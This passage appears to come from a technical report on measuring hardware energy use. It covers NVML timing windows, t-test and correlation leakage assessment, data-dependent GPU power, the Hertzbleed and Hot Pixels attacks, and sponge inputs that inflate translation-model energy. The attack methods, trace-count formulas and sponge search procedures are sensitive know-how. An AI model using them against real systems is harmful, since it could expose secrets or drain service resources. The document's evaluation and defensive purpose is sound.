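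They then kept the window at 5 seconds and varied the cooldown from 0 to 10 seconds. Average energy closely followed the GPU's temperature at the start of the measurement. The readings again settled with a 5-second cooldown, which was long enough to bring the GPUs below 32°C. Wu and colleagues warn that the cooldown needed depends on the server's cooling, so other evaluators should repeat the test on their own machines.

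The precautions make measurement slow. Each configuration took about 13 seconds to measure, including set-up and warm-up, and these measurements made up 97% of the time spent searching for good schedules.

The window calculation is simple. Take a kernel that runs for 2 milliseconds and a counter that updates every 100. A single execution will usually fall between two updates, so about 98 attempts in 100 would show no energy use at all, and the other two would show 100 milliseconds' worth. Filling a 5-second window takes

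5,000 ms ÷ 2 ms = 2,500 executions.

The errors from stale counter readings at the two ends of the window partly cancel, so the net timing error is never more than 100 milliseconds. As a share of the window, that is

100 ms ÷ 5,000 ms = 2%.

Dividing the measured energy by 2,500 gives the energy per execution, with the same limit of about 2%. The gaps in the A100's power sensor are a separate problem, and so is caching. When a kernel runs 2,500 times on the same data, that data may already be in the cache, so the kernel may use less energy than it would in a real program.

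MUC.DAI, a centre at Munich University of Applied Sciences, also found that NVML's energy counters often returned stale values at intervals below 100 milliseconds and behaved very differently between platforms. It recommends calculating energy from power readings over time rather than trusting an unchecked counter. On Intel CPUs, RAPL readings were stable at intervals of 10 milliseconds or more, so measurement windows can be shorter than on GPUs.

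*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* instead locks the clock, heats the GPU until its temperature stops changing, and takes the median of 30 windows of about 2 seconds each. It measures both kernels in a comparison back to back in one session, because NVML's baseline drifts. Heating and cooling both make the starting temperature repeatable. Cooling suits a search through many configurations, but the chip is then cooler than it would be during a long job, so the measurement probably understates that job's energy. Only a steady warm state is practical for a leakage test, because a 5-second pause after each of 11,000 traces would add more than 15 hours.

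### When to subtract idle power

Subtracting idle power leaves the dynamic energy, the part that the workload's own activity causes:

dynamic energy = total energy − idle power × run time

Choosing between total and dynamic energy as the measure can reverse a result. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 1.7B on 16 A100s, a technique that overlaps computation with communication cut each training step from 5.60 to 5.31 seconds and total energy from 26,745 to 26,541 joules, but dynamic energy rose from 21,374 to 21,445 joules. The technique made the GPUs do slightly more work and saved energy only because they finished sooner. Total energy is the relevant figure for electricity bills, while dynamic energy better measures what the circuits did.

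Subtracting idle energy also makes percentage differences look larger. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* reports that one of two equally fast kernels used 11.6% less dynamic energy, 1,802 millijoules against 2,038. The percentage saving in total energy would be smaller, since both kernels' totals include the same idle energy. The difference is probably real, because the instruction counts independently explain it. The kernel that used less energy compiled to 56 instructions and the other to 216, and the extra instructions added no time because both kernels were waiting on memory.

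Idle power has no standard value even for one type of GPU. For an A100, the protocol behind that comparison subtracted 76.7 watts, the figures from Wu and colleagues work out to about 60, and Vamja and colleagues found about 85. The cards may have been different versions, and "idle" can mean different things. Wu and colleagues used the draw of a GPU that was ready to compute but had no significant work, which is a sensible baseline because a GPU in a deeper sleep state draws less. The choice of idle value hardly matters for a leakage test, because subtracting the same constant from every trace doesn't change the differences between them.

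### Comparing devices

Green Coding's *Best practices* advises developers never to judge software by comparing measurements from different machines, at least when the margins are small. NVML's calibration error alone justifies this advice, because it differs from card to card by several per cent. A second device is still useful if the evaluator runs both workloads on it. If workload B uses 8% more energy than A on one card and 7% more on another, the results agree, even if the cards' absolute readings differ widely.

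### Signal-to-noise ratio

A leakage test looks for the part of a trace's variation that follows the secret. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares this part with the rest:

SNR = variance of the average power across secret values ÷ variance of the power while the secret stays the same

Suppose a secret bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the chip draws 200.0 watts on average for a 0 and 200.4 for a 1. Each average is 0.2 watts from the midpoint, so the variance of the signal is 0.2² = 0.04. If runs with the same bit vary with a standard deviation of 2 watts, the variance of the noise is 4 and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 0.04/4 = 0.01. One trace is too noisy to read the bit reliably, but averaging 100 traces with the same bit divides the noise variance by 100 and raises the SNR to 1.

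The evaluator calculates the SNR separately for each moment in the trace, so the traces have to line up. If the instrument does not share the chip's clock, Brkić's *Power Analysis Attacks 101* recommends taking five to seven samples per clock cycle and then realigning the traces. For an A100 at 1,410 MHz, that would require at least 7 billion samples a second. GPU traces normally have far fewer samples per second, so each sample blends many cycles, which weakens any brief signal.

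### The fixed-versus-random t-test

The usual first test for leakage is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). As *Rosita++* (2021) explains, the 2016 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825 builds on it. The evaluator records one group of traces with the same fixed input every time and another with random inputs, choosing between the two at random for each trace. Welch's t-test then compares the groups at each moment:

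t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a group's average power, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. By convention, t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates leakage. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes researchers applying the same threshold to chips before and after manufacture. It also covers a TVLA study of leakage through frequency throttling, so the method can be used on more than direct power readings.

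An evaluator can test whether a neural network's traces depend on a private input by varying the input and keeping the model the same, or whether they depend on the weights by varying the weights and keeping the input the same. Everything else has to match. If the fixed prompt has 50 tokens and the random ones have between 10 and 500, the test will detect a large difference simply because longer prompts take more work. The fixed input also has to reach the chip by the same route as the random ones, because an input already in the cache will stand out whatever it contains.

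Suppose the group averages differ by 0.4 watts and each group has a standard deviation of 2 watts. With 100 traces per group, t is 1.4, which is unremarkable. It rises to 4.5 with about 1,010 traces per group and to 14 with 10,000, although the size of the leak hasn't changed. With a million traces per group, even a difference of 0.04 watts would give a t of 14, so t should never be used to measure how large a leak is.

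The threshold of 4.5 corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 7 in a million. But *Rosita++* notes that this assumes a single independent test, and a trace contains many samples. A tenth of a second at 10 million samples a second gives a million of them. If they were all independent, about seven would cross the threshold by chance. Neighbouring samples are usually related, so the real number is hard to predict, but a few isolated peaks just above 4.5 in a long trace are weak evidence of a real difference. The evaluator can raise the threshold to account for this. For a million independent tests, a threshold of about 6.8 keeps the overall false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000.

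Another remedy is to collect the data twice. *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) tested encryption software on a small microcontroller, and counted a leak only if it appeared at the same moment in two separate sets of traces from the same set-up. In the example of a million independent moments, this would reduce the expected number of false alarms from seven to about 0.00005. Repeating the collection does not help against a systematic error such as the cached input, which would appear in both sets.

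### What a t-test result leaves open

A significant result shows that the traces for one particular input differ on average from the traces for random inputs, but an attacker may still be unable to recover anything useful. The difference may come from something the attacker already knows, such as prompt length, or there may be no practical way to infer a secret from it.

A negative result is just as limited, because other fixed inputs or more traces could still reveal a leak, as *Rosita++* stresses. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) shows that the outcome can be completely unrelated to the level of security. Its example uses masking, which splits each sensitive value into random parts so that no single part reveals it. The masked design looks very safe in the t-test but is easy to break.

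The t-test compares averages, but masking can make the average power the same for every secret while the variance, or some other feature of the distribution, still depends on the secret. An evaluator can also apply the test to squared deviations from the average. *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider and Moradi, 2015) describes practical cases in which different kinds of t-test exposed leaks in supposedly secure designs. Standaert still considers such tests useful for finding the simplest statistical feature that depends on the secret. They cannot certify a design as safe, and the evaluator has to try to recover a secret to show that it is at risk.

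### Correlation and the number of traces

In correlation analysis, the attacker guesses part of a secret, predicts how the power would vary if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measured traces. The prediction usually relies on a simple model of the hardware, such as Hamming weight or Hamming distance. The Hamming weight of a value is its number of 1 bits, so 00110011 has a weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that flip when the chip replaces one with the other. Brkić notes that Hamming distance is the model for attacks on hardware implementations, and that these attacks are harder than attacks on software.

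For a neural network, the secret might be one 8-bit weight. The attacker feeds in many known inputs and measures the power during each run. They then multiply each input by a guessed weight, compute the Hamming weight of each product, and correlate these values with the measured power. They repeat this calculation for all 256 possible weights. With enough traces, the correct guess should have the highest correlation.

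Noise lowers the correlation even for a correct guess. If the power model is perfect, the two quantities are linked by

ρ = √(SNR ÷ (1 + SNR))

where ρ is the correlation. An SNR of 0.01 gives a correlation of about 0.1. The standard formula for the number of traces needed is

n = 3 + 8 × (z ÷ ln((1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)))²

where z depends on the chosen confidence and is 3.719 for 99.99%. For a correlation of 0.05, the logarithm of 1.05 ÷ 0.95 is 0.1001, and 3.719 ÷ 0.1001 is about 37.2. Squaring that, multiplying by 8 and adding 3 gives about 11,000 traces.

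The formula comes from comparing two correlations, one from the correct guess and one from a wrong guess whose true correlation is zero. Half the logarithm in the formula is a rescaled correlation whose random error is approximately normal with variance 1 ÷ (n − 3). The difference between two rescaled correlations has twice that variance, and n must be large enough for the correct guess to give the higher correlation with the chosen confidence.

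| Correlation | Traces needed at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2,750 |
| 0.05 | about 11,000 |
| 0.01 | about 277,000 |

When the correlation is small, halving it quadruples the number of traces needed, so the formula is useful for planning a defence as well as an attack. *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (Mangard, 2004) develops a statistical method of this kind so that chip designers can estimate how many more measurements an attacker would need against each countermeasure, and compare combinations before building anything.

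The number can still be too low because the 99.99% applies to one wrong guess, and an 8-bit weight has 255 of them. This leaves up to a 2.5% chance that at least one scores higher than the correct guess. Accounting for all 255 raises the number of traces needed at a correlation of 0.05 to about 19,500. Wrong guesses may also have a nonzero correlation. Doubling a whole number in binary shifts its bits one place to the left, so weights of 3 and 6 give products with the same Hamming weight unless the result overflows. No number of traces will separate these two guesses with a Hamming weight model, so the attacker needs a better model.

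### Splitting data for a classifier

Many attacks and inspection methods use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled traces to recognise a model or a type of workload. The developer trains it on some traces and tests it on the rest. How they divide the traces can matter more than which classifier they choose.

A random split is the easiest option and usually too generous. Suppose a researcher records model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, when the room is warmer. A random split puts traces from both days into both the training and the test set. The classifier can score well by recognising the temperature, and nothing in the test will reveal this. Cutting one long recording into overlapping pieces is worse, because near-copies of the training data end up in the test set. The split should follow the claim that the researcher wants to make:

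| Claim | What the test set must contain |
|---|---|
| It works on another day | Whole recording sessions that are absent from training, with every class in several sessions |
| It works on another machine | Devices that are absent from training |
| It recognises a type of work, such as training, in any model | Models, and preferably model families, that are absent from training |

An attacker who owns the same type of GPU as the victim but cannot collect training data on the victim's card needs to split the training and test sets by device. A 5% calibration error in one card's power sensor is 15 watts at 300 watts, more than the difference between many workloads. An inspector who wants to detect training runs needs to split by model as well, since an operator with something to hide is unlikely to run a model from the inspector's training set. Any tuning of the classifier should use only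 sessions from the training set, because repeated adjustments against the test set gradually turn it into training data.

The split also determines how much evidence there is. Ten thousand traces from two cards still sample only two cards. Even if a classifier worked on five out of five new cards picked at random, the true failure rate across cards of that type could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

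A closed list of candidates also inflates accuracy, because the classifier only has to pick the nearest match on the list. On the laptop that Zhan and colleagues tested, the three vision-language models drew 52.4, 76.8 and 90.5 watts. Boundaries halfway between these figures would separate the three models almost perfectly, but any other model that drew between about 65 and 84 watts would be labelled Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

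Longer lists are harder because the candidates lie closer together. If readings vary with a standard deviation of 3 watts, a classifier would confuse two models 24 watts apart about once in 32,000 readings, but it would confuse two models 3 watts apart 31% of the time. An accuracy of 99% on a list of three very different models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a list of a hundred. A more realistic test includes traces from models that are not on the list, allows the answer "none of these", and reports how often the classifier gives an unlisted model a listed name.

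## Measuring how data values change power and speed

Two dense matrix multiplications of the same size involve the same number of operations, but one can draw two-thirds more power than the other because its matrices hold different values. If the extra power forces the chip to slow down, the values affect speed too. An evaluator who overlooks this can mistake an effect of the data for a difference between two programs, and an attacker can use it to learn something about the data.

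### Why the order of the operands matters

An arithmetic unit receives new operands in every cycle. Its input circuits switch only where a new bit differs from the old one, so the Hamming distance between successive operands is a rough guide to the energy used. Take four 8-bit operands, two of them 00001111 and two 11110000, in two different orders:

| Cycle | Sorted order | Bits flipped | Alternating order | Bits flipped |
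|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00001111 | – | 00001111 | – |
| 2 | 00001111 | 0 | 11110000 | 8 |
| 3 | 11110000 | 8 | 00001111 | 8 |
| 4 | 11110000 | 0 | 11110000 | 8 |
| Total | | 8 | | 24 |

Both sequences contain the same numbers, and every operand has four 1 bits, but the alternating order flips three times as many bits.

Real hardware is harder to predict because some bit flips in a multiplier cause more switching than others. A GPU also interleaves the work of many threads in each arithmetic unit, so the order of the operands is not obvious from the matrix. Researchers therefore try different patterns and measure the result.

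### Data-dependent power on GPUs

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 double-precision matrices on A100s rated at 400 watts. In one test, every element was 2.0 in the first matrix and 0.5 in the second. In the other, each element was a random number between 0 and 1. The GPU drew about 239 watts with the fixed values and 398 watts with the random ones, 67% more. The random run was also 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy per operation. Power differed by less than 2% between the three machines they tried, far too little to explain the gap.

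They then filled half of each matrix with random numbers and half with zeros. Power rose as they spread the random numbers more evenly over the rows and columns, until it matched the power used for completely random matrices. Next they replaced the random numbers with a single constant. When the constant filled whole rows or columns, power never exceeded about 75% of the GPU's rating. When the constant and zeros formed a checkerboard, power came close to the full rating because neighbouring values kept alternating, as in the second sequence above.

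The effect also appears in the number formats that neural networks use. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers on an A100 rated at 300 watts. They ran the 16-bit tests with and without tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units. They used 2,048 × 2,048 matrices and averaged each result over ten sets of random numbers. They ran all the tests on one rented virtual machine because readings sometimes shifted by up to 10 watts when the machine changed.

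The largest change in power was 38%. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that bit flips cause the changes but did not test this directly. The last column shows how bit flips could explain each result.

| Change to the matrices | Effect on power | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spread of values around zero | Almost none | Neighbouring values are as unlike as before |
| Higher average with the same spread | Lower for floating-point numbers | The values share their leading bits |
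| Only a few distinct values | Lower | Successive operands are often identical |
| Random bits flipped in identical values | Higher | Successive operands differ more |
| Values sorted by size | Lower | Neighbouring values are similar |
| Zeros added to a random matrix | Lower | Zeros often follow zeros |
| Zeros added to a sorted matrix | Highest at 30–40% zeros for floating-point numbers | Zeros interrupt runs of similar values |

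Unlike chips that skip zeros, the GPU carried out every multiplication, and the zeros only made some of them cheaper.

An H100 and a V100 showed the same trends. The trends were weaker on an older Quadro RTX 6000, which needed smaller matrices because it throttled on large ones. Across all the patterns, power tended to be lower when the two matrices had more bits in common or fewer 1 bits, but there were exceptions. Hamming distance can help choose which patterns to test, but it cannot replace measuring their power.

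### Data-dependent speed on CPUs

Cornebize and Legrand (2019), in *DGEMM performance is data-dependent*, found that the speed of matrix multiplication depends on the contents of the matrices. They first noticed the effect while trying to predict the run time of a supercomputer benchmark, when their test multiplications took a different amount of time from those in the benchmark.

After a ten-minute warm-up, each machine multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on every core while its clock frequency was logged once a second. On Intel Xeon Gold 6130 processors, multiplication was fastest for matrices filled with a constant, slower for matrices whose elements rose steadily from 0 to 1, and slowest for random matrices. Clock frequencies followed the same order, with the highest for the constant matrices.

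The matrices with steadily rising values, the middle case, helped to rule out other explanations. If the processor stored the results of frequent calculations, or the operating system merged identical pages of memory, multiplication would speed up for the constant matrices but not for the rising ones. Fewer bit flips would speed up both, since neighbouring elements in a rising sequence share many bits. To test the bit-flip explanation, Cornebize and Legrand generated random matrices and forced some of the low-order bits to be the same in every element. The more bits they fixed, the higher the clock frequency and the faster the multiplication.

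Data values changed the speed on five of the nine computer clusters tested. Two clusters had Intel Broadwell processors, but only one showed the effect, so processor design alone cannot explain it.

### When a power difference becomes a time difference

Data affects speed through power only if the chip reaches a power or temperature limit and lowers its clock. Suppose a chip has a top clock of 1,400 MHz and draws 60 watts of static power. At the top clock, processing data set A adds 200 watts of dynamic power and processing data set B adds 230, for totals of 260 and 290 watts. Under a 300-watt limit, the chip stays at its top clock for both, so they take the same time.

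Now lower the limit to 250 watts, which leaves 190 for dynamic power. If the voltage stays the same, dynamic power is proportional to the clock frequency, so the new clocks are

A: 1,400 × 190 ÷ 200 = 1,330 MHz

B: 1,400 × 190 ÷ 230 ≈ 1,157 MHz

A power meter now shows 250 watts for both, but B takes 15% longer, so the difference appears in the run time instead of the power reading. Real chips usually lower the voltage along with the clock. This saves extra power, so the clock doesn't have to drop as far.

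Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Hot Pixels*, saw both situations on GPUs. Their test program shifted the bits of a fixed value back and forth, and each additional position shifted flipped four more bits. On an AMD Radeon RX 6600 running at its 100-watt limit, the clock speed fell as the number of flips rose, with a correlation of −0.994. An NVIDIA RTX 3060 held its clock at 1.92 GHz, and its power rose instead.

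Horace He's *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024) compares speeds at different GPU power limits. As the limit fell from 330 watts, the speed advantage of multiplying zeros instead of random numbers grew. The advantage shrank at 100 watts, the lowest setting, perhaps because even multiplying zeros then required more power than the limit allowed.

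This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the studies:

| Test | Was the chip at a limit? | Effect on power | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalachandra and colleagues, A100 | Almost certainly with random values (398 of 400 watts) | 67% higher | 4% slower |
| Bhalachandra and colleagues, AMD server CPU | No (188 of 280 watts) | 19% higher | None |
| Gregersen and colleagues, A100 | No, by choice of matrix size | Up to 38% | None |
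| Cornebize and Legrand, Intel server CPU | Probably, since the clock fell | Not measured | Random values slower |
| Taneja and colleagues, RX 6600 | Yes | Small | Clock fell |
| Taneja and colleagues, RTX 3060 | Held at its top clock | Rose | None |

Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size of 2,048 because it was the largest power of two that did not consistently throttle their A100. Their finding that run times agreed to within microseconds therefore applies to a chip running below its power limit. Larger multiplications are more likely to reach a limit. Singhania and colleagues found that a compute-heavy 8,192 × 8,192 multiplication made the firmware on AMD's MI300X lower the clock within the first few runs.

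*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes software for training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Its developers compared two ways of moving data between GPUs, and one seemed to make the multiplications faster. But one version had normal random weights, while the other used whatever values were already in uninitialised memory. The advantage disappeared when both versions used the same weights.

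They then timed the grouped and dense multiplications outside any training run, on a B300 GPU. The grouped version handles several experts in one call, and the dense version is a single large multiplication.

| Weights | Grouped multiplication | Dense multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Normal random | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Uniform random | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
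| One constant | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Throttling is a plausible cause, since the same type of GPU slowed down at its power limit in a separate stress test. But nobody recorded the clock or power during these runs, and each figure is the median of only five calls. Bit flips also do not obviously explain why using a constant reduced the run time by a third in the grouped version but hardly at all in the dense one. The developers do not identify the cause, and their figures show only that weight values can change speed considerably on this GPU.

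To test whether throttling causes a time difference between two data sets, an evaluator can run both at the normal settings, then again with the clock locked low enough that neither reaches a throttling limit. Taneja and colleagues did this for an image filter on the RX 6600 and the Apple M1's GPU. The time difference between black and white pixels disappeared at a fixed clock, so throttling had caused it. If a difference remains, it has another cause, such as the value-dependent timing of some CPU matrix units.

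The test also has to last long enough for the processor to throttle. Power limits take effect within seconds, but a fanless laptop heats up slowly. An M1 MacBook Air ran for 300 to 3,000 seconds before it throttled, depending on the instruction, so a one-minute test would have found no effect on speed.

### Hertzbleed

Cryptographers protect programs against timing attacks by making them constant-time, meaning they carry out the same instructions whatever the secret key is. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella et al., 2022) showed that this is not enough on a processor that throttles.

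The first experiments measured how data affects power and clock speed on an Intel i7-9700. Each test ran twice, once with the clock fixed to measure power and once at the normal settings to measure the clock. Without a fixed clock, a power limit would have partly hidden the differences in power. Increasing the Hamming distance between successive results raised power by up to 0.75 watts and lowered the clock. Increasing the number of 1 bits raised power by up to 1.11 watts and also lowered the clock, even when no operand changed from one instruction to the next. The two effects add up, so a long run of zeros saves power both because it has no 1 bits and because its successive values are the same.

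Their attack on SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, relied on such runs of zeros. The attacker sent a server many specially constructed messages at once. If one bit of the server's key differed from the bit before it, almost all the later values in the calculation became zero. The processor then drew less power, ran at a higher clock speed and answered sooner. Sending many requests at once made the difference in power last long enough to affect the clock speed. Recovering the 378-bit key one bit at a time took 36 hours against Cloudflare's software and 89 hours against Microsoft's.

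SIKE was an unusually easy target, because one bit could change thousands of later operations. In 2023, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues tested two other systems in *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*. Recovering a message protected by Classic McEliece took 17.5 days. In a version of ECDSA, a common digital signature method, response times also depended on secret values, but extracting the key would have taken more than 200 days. Both tests needed a server configured to accept enough requests to keep the processor fully busy. On a newer Intel chip, the ECDSA leak persisted even in a mode meant to make instruction timing independent of data.

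### Hot Pixels

A web page can display part of another site inside a frame, but the browser prevents it from reading the frame's contents. In Taneja and colleagues' attack, the page enlarges one pixel of the frame, turns it black or white and repeatedly applies a demanding image filter to it. White pixels contain more 1 bits, so processing them uses more power, which lowers the clock speed and makes the filter take longer. The page can therefore tell whether the pixel is black or white by timing the filter alone.

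The attack recovered a recognisable copy of a logo through Chrome on phones, laptops and desktop GPUs, at about 0.1 bits per second. On the RX 6600, each pixel took around 8 seconds, so a 100 × 100 image would take about 22 hours. The attack also worked on the RTX 3060, whose clock had stayed steady in the bit-shifting test. The image filter may have been a heavier load. A chip that shows no timing leak with one workload may still show one with another.

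On Apple computers, ordinary programs could also read the GPU's power and clock speed directly. Taneja and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 100 websites from these readings on a Mac Mini. Its first guess was right 51% of the time on the same machine and 27% of the time on a MacBook Air eight hours later. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

A GPU that runs a neural network under a power cap meets the basic condition for such leaks, but these attacks targeted encryption and browsers. Prompts would probably be harder to recover, because the two kinds of random weights changed run time on the B300 by only 2 to 4%, while a longer answer can multiply it several times. An attacker would need to hold the amount of work constant and repeat the same secret computation many times.

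### How vendors responded

Intel and AMD both rated Hertzbleed medium severity, according to HotHardware's *Hertzbleed Boost Clock Snooping Security Flaw Steals Crypto Keys*. Neither planned to change its processors' microcode, and both left the fix to software developers. AMD suggested masking, hiding the power signal or changing keys regularly. Intel's *Determine security ramifications to protect personal data and information* adds that programs already hardened against power analysis are not vulnerable.

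HKCERT's *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* quotes Jerry Bryant of Intel as doubting that the attack was "practical outside of a lab environment". That seems fair for ECDSA but too dismissive for SIKE, where the researchers extracted complete keys from production software, although over a fast local network. Cloudflare and Microsoft responded by adding a check that rejects the malicious messages. According to the researchers' Hertzbleed website, the check slowed message handling by 5% in Cloudflare's software and 11% in Microsoft's. Other researchers have since broken SIKE with a purely mathematical attack.

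Switching off the processor's boost mode, which lets it exceed its base clock, kept the clock constant in the researchers' tests. They advise against this because it greatly reduces performance and does not work on every system. Intel notes that a processor can still throttle with boost off.

Apple, NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm, Intel and Google all acknowledged the problem reported in *Hot Pixels*. Safari already protected framed pages by withholding the cookies that would load private content. In May 2023, Chrome's developers were still deciding what to do about the related attack in *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*.

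### Choosing data for a benchmark

Benchmarks often fill their matrices with zeros or random numbers because the values do not affect the number of operations. Zeros make a chip look more efficient than it is, and also faster if it is running near its power limit. Horace He measured 258 trillion operations per second in his own benchmark and 288 in a standard profiling tool. The tool's result was 12% higher because its default matrices contained more predictable values.

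The error matters even more when engineers plan a power supply. At the A100 figures above, eight GPUs draw 1.9 kilowatts with fixed values and 3.2 kilowatts with random ones. Random values are better for estimating peak power, but they may overstate the consumption of a real model whose values contain many zeros or repetitions. To measure typical consumption, an evaluator should load a trained model and give it real inputs.

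Two programs being compared should load identical weights. If that is impossible, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* recommends generating both sets of weights by the same method, with the same random seed, scale, number format and memory layout. Uninitialised memory is the worst option because its contents depend on whatever ran before, so nobody can reproduce the result.

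Leakage tests also need realistic data. A fixed input of all zeros will probably be distinguishable from random inputs on almost any chip, but that is weak evidence that an attacker could tell two ordinary prompts or images apart.

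## Measuring inputs designed to waste energy

In the tests described so far, changing the values in a matrix raised a chip's power draw by up to two-thirds without adding any operations. An input that makes a network do more work can raise energy use much further. Shumailov and colleagues' sponge examples used up to 41 times as much energy as ordinary text in a translation model, but only 1 to 3% more than ordinary photographs in image classifiers. Later researchers looked for bigger effects in image classifiers and other small networks, but many of their energy figures were simulated or calculated rather than measured.

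### The energy gap

The energy gap is the difference in energy use between an average input and the worst input of the same size. It comes from longer computation and denser activations.

Computation takes longer when the same amount of text is split into more tokens. A translation model splits text using a fixed dictionary of common words and word parts. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that takes 4 tokens. One typing mistake raises that to 7, and a string of the same length with a slash after every letter takes 16. The output can grow even more, because the model keeps generating until it produces an end marker.

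Chips that skip zeros use more energy when activations are denser, meaning that fewer of them are zero. In image classifiers, the zeros come almost entirely from ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero. These classifiers usually rescale every picture to one size, so an attacker cannot lengthen the computation and can only try to make the activations denser.

### Searching for costly inputs

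The search method behind the Azure attack needs only measurements of the time or energy each input takes. It starts with a pool of random inputs, measures them, and keeps the 10% that take the most. It then combines these in pairs, for instance by joining the left half of one sentence to the right half of another, makes a few random changes, and measures again. The results usually stopped improving within 100 rounds. Attackers who have the model's parameters can estimate the number of operations instead of measuring time or energy.

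The other method uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each pixel would change the activations. It adjusts an image step by step to increase the total size of the activations in all layers. The method requires access to the model's parameters. Shumailov and colleagues used it only on images because text cannot change in arbitrarily small steps.

They measured the results on three platforms. RAPL gave the energy of an Intel Xeon server processor, and NVML gave that of a GTX 1080 Ti, a GPU with a 250-watt limit. The third platform was a simulator of an ASIC, a custom chip, that skips zeros. It counts operations and memory accesses, then adds 1,950 picojoules for each 32-bit value fetched from DRAM and 3.7 picojoules for each multiplication. A network that made a million fetches and 100 million multiplications would use

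1.95 mJ + 0.37 mJ = 2.32 mJ.

The list of charges has no entry for static power, and the simulator is too coarse to give run times.

### Results on text

These GPU results compare inputs made by attackers with full access to the model against ordinary text of the same length. WMT is a yearly translation competition whose data researchers use to train and test models.

| Task | Characters | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
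|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Resolving pronouns | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French, WMT14 | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German, WMT16 | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× |
| English to German, WMT18 | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian, WMT19 | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

Random text uses extra energy because unfamiliar strings break into many tokens. An attacker can therefore waste some energy without any search, so a fair test of a search method should include random text as a second baseline. When Shumailov and colleagues sent sponge examples made for one translation model to three others, GPU energy rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, only slightly more than with random characters.

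In a second set of measurements, the energy used by the WMT16 English–German model rose by a factor of 41 on the GPU, 34 on the CPU and 36 in the simulator.

### Checking the figures with watts

Average power is a quick way to see where extra energy comes from. For the WMT16 model on the GPU:

Ordinary text: 6.36 J ÷ 0.056 s ≈ 114 W

Sponge example: 260 J ÷ 2.41 s ≈ 108 W

GPU power stayed near 110 watts, so the extra energy all came from the longer running time. A defender who monitored only the GPU's power draw would see nothing unusual. On the CPU, dividing energy by time gives 45 watts for ordinary text and 57 watts for the sponge example, so higher power also contributed a little, perhaps because the longer run kept more of the processor busy.

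The same check shows that the paper's first results table labels GPU times with the wrong unit. The table lists 8.57 joules and 0.09 milliseconds for an ordinary English–German translation, which would mean a 250-watt card drew 95 kilowatts. The times must be in seconds, which gives a plausible 95 watts.

The two sets of measurements also differ for the WMT16 model, with a 28-fold rise in energy use in one and a 41-fold rise in the other. The sponge examples used similar amounts of energy, 239 and 260 joules. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which was 8.57 joules in one set and 6.36 in the other.

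The 41-fold rise probably depends as much on the model's maximum output length as on the attack. In the simulator, the energy of the WMT16 sponge examples varied by only about one part in a million, while that of ordinary sentences varied by 19%, so the sponge examples probably all ran until the model reached that limit. Gu and colleagues describe a later attack, NMTSloth, that changes a single character or token to delay the end marker. Its developers found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal sentence needs. Current language models have the same weakness, and their limits are much higher.

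Results for very short tasks are less reliable. In the grammar task with 30 characters, GPU energy rose by 28% while run time fell by 18%, which would require 56% more average power. Each run took about 30 milliseconds, too short for NVML to measure power reliably, so sensor lag seems a more likely explanation than such a large change in power.

### Results on images

Shumailov and colleagues tested seven image classifiers in the simulator. The best sponge images raised the energy use of ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, by 3%, from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules.

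A simple limit explains why the effect is so small. The energy ratio divides a network's energy on a chip that skips zeros by its energy on the same chip without skipping. ResNet-18 has a ratio of 0.871 on ordinary photographs, so skipping saves about 13%. Even an image that left no zeros at all could raise energy by only

1 ÷ 0.871 − 1 ≈ 15%.

The sponge images brought the ratio to 0.899.

Activation density overstated the attack's effect when it was measured only at the outputs of ReLU layers. There it rose 15%, from 0.596 to 0.685. Over the whole network it rose 3%, from 0.869 to 0.896, which matches the rise in simulated energy. Papers that report density should therefore state which layers the figure covers.

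Shumailov and colleagues also tried to measure the effect on real hardware, using MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones. They ran about 30,000 images to let the temperature settle and shuffled ordinary, random and sponge images together. On the CPU, sponge images took 1.5% more energy, and 100 to 300 measurements of each type were enough to detect the difference. The paper gives the simulated increase as more than 7% but does not name the baseline. Its table gives 2.9% over ordinary photographs and 8.3% over random noise, so the 7% probably refers to noise. Unlike random text, random noise takes little energy for an image classifier to process, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the attack's effect.

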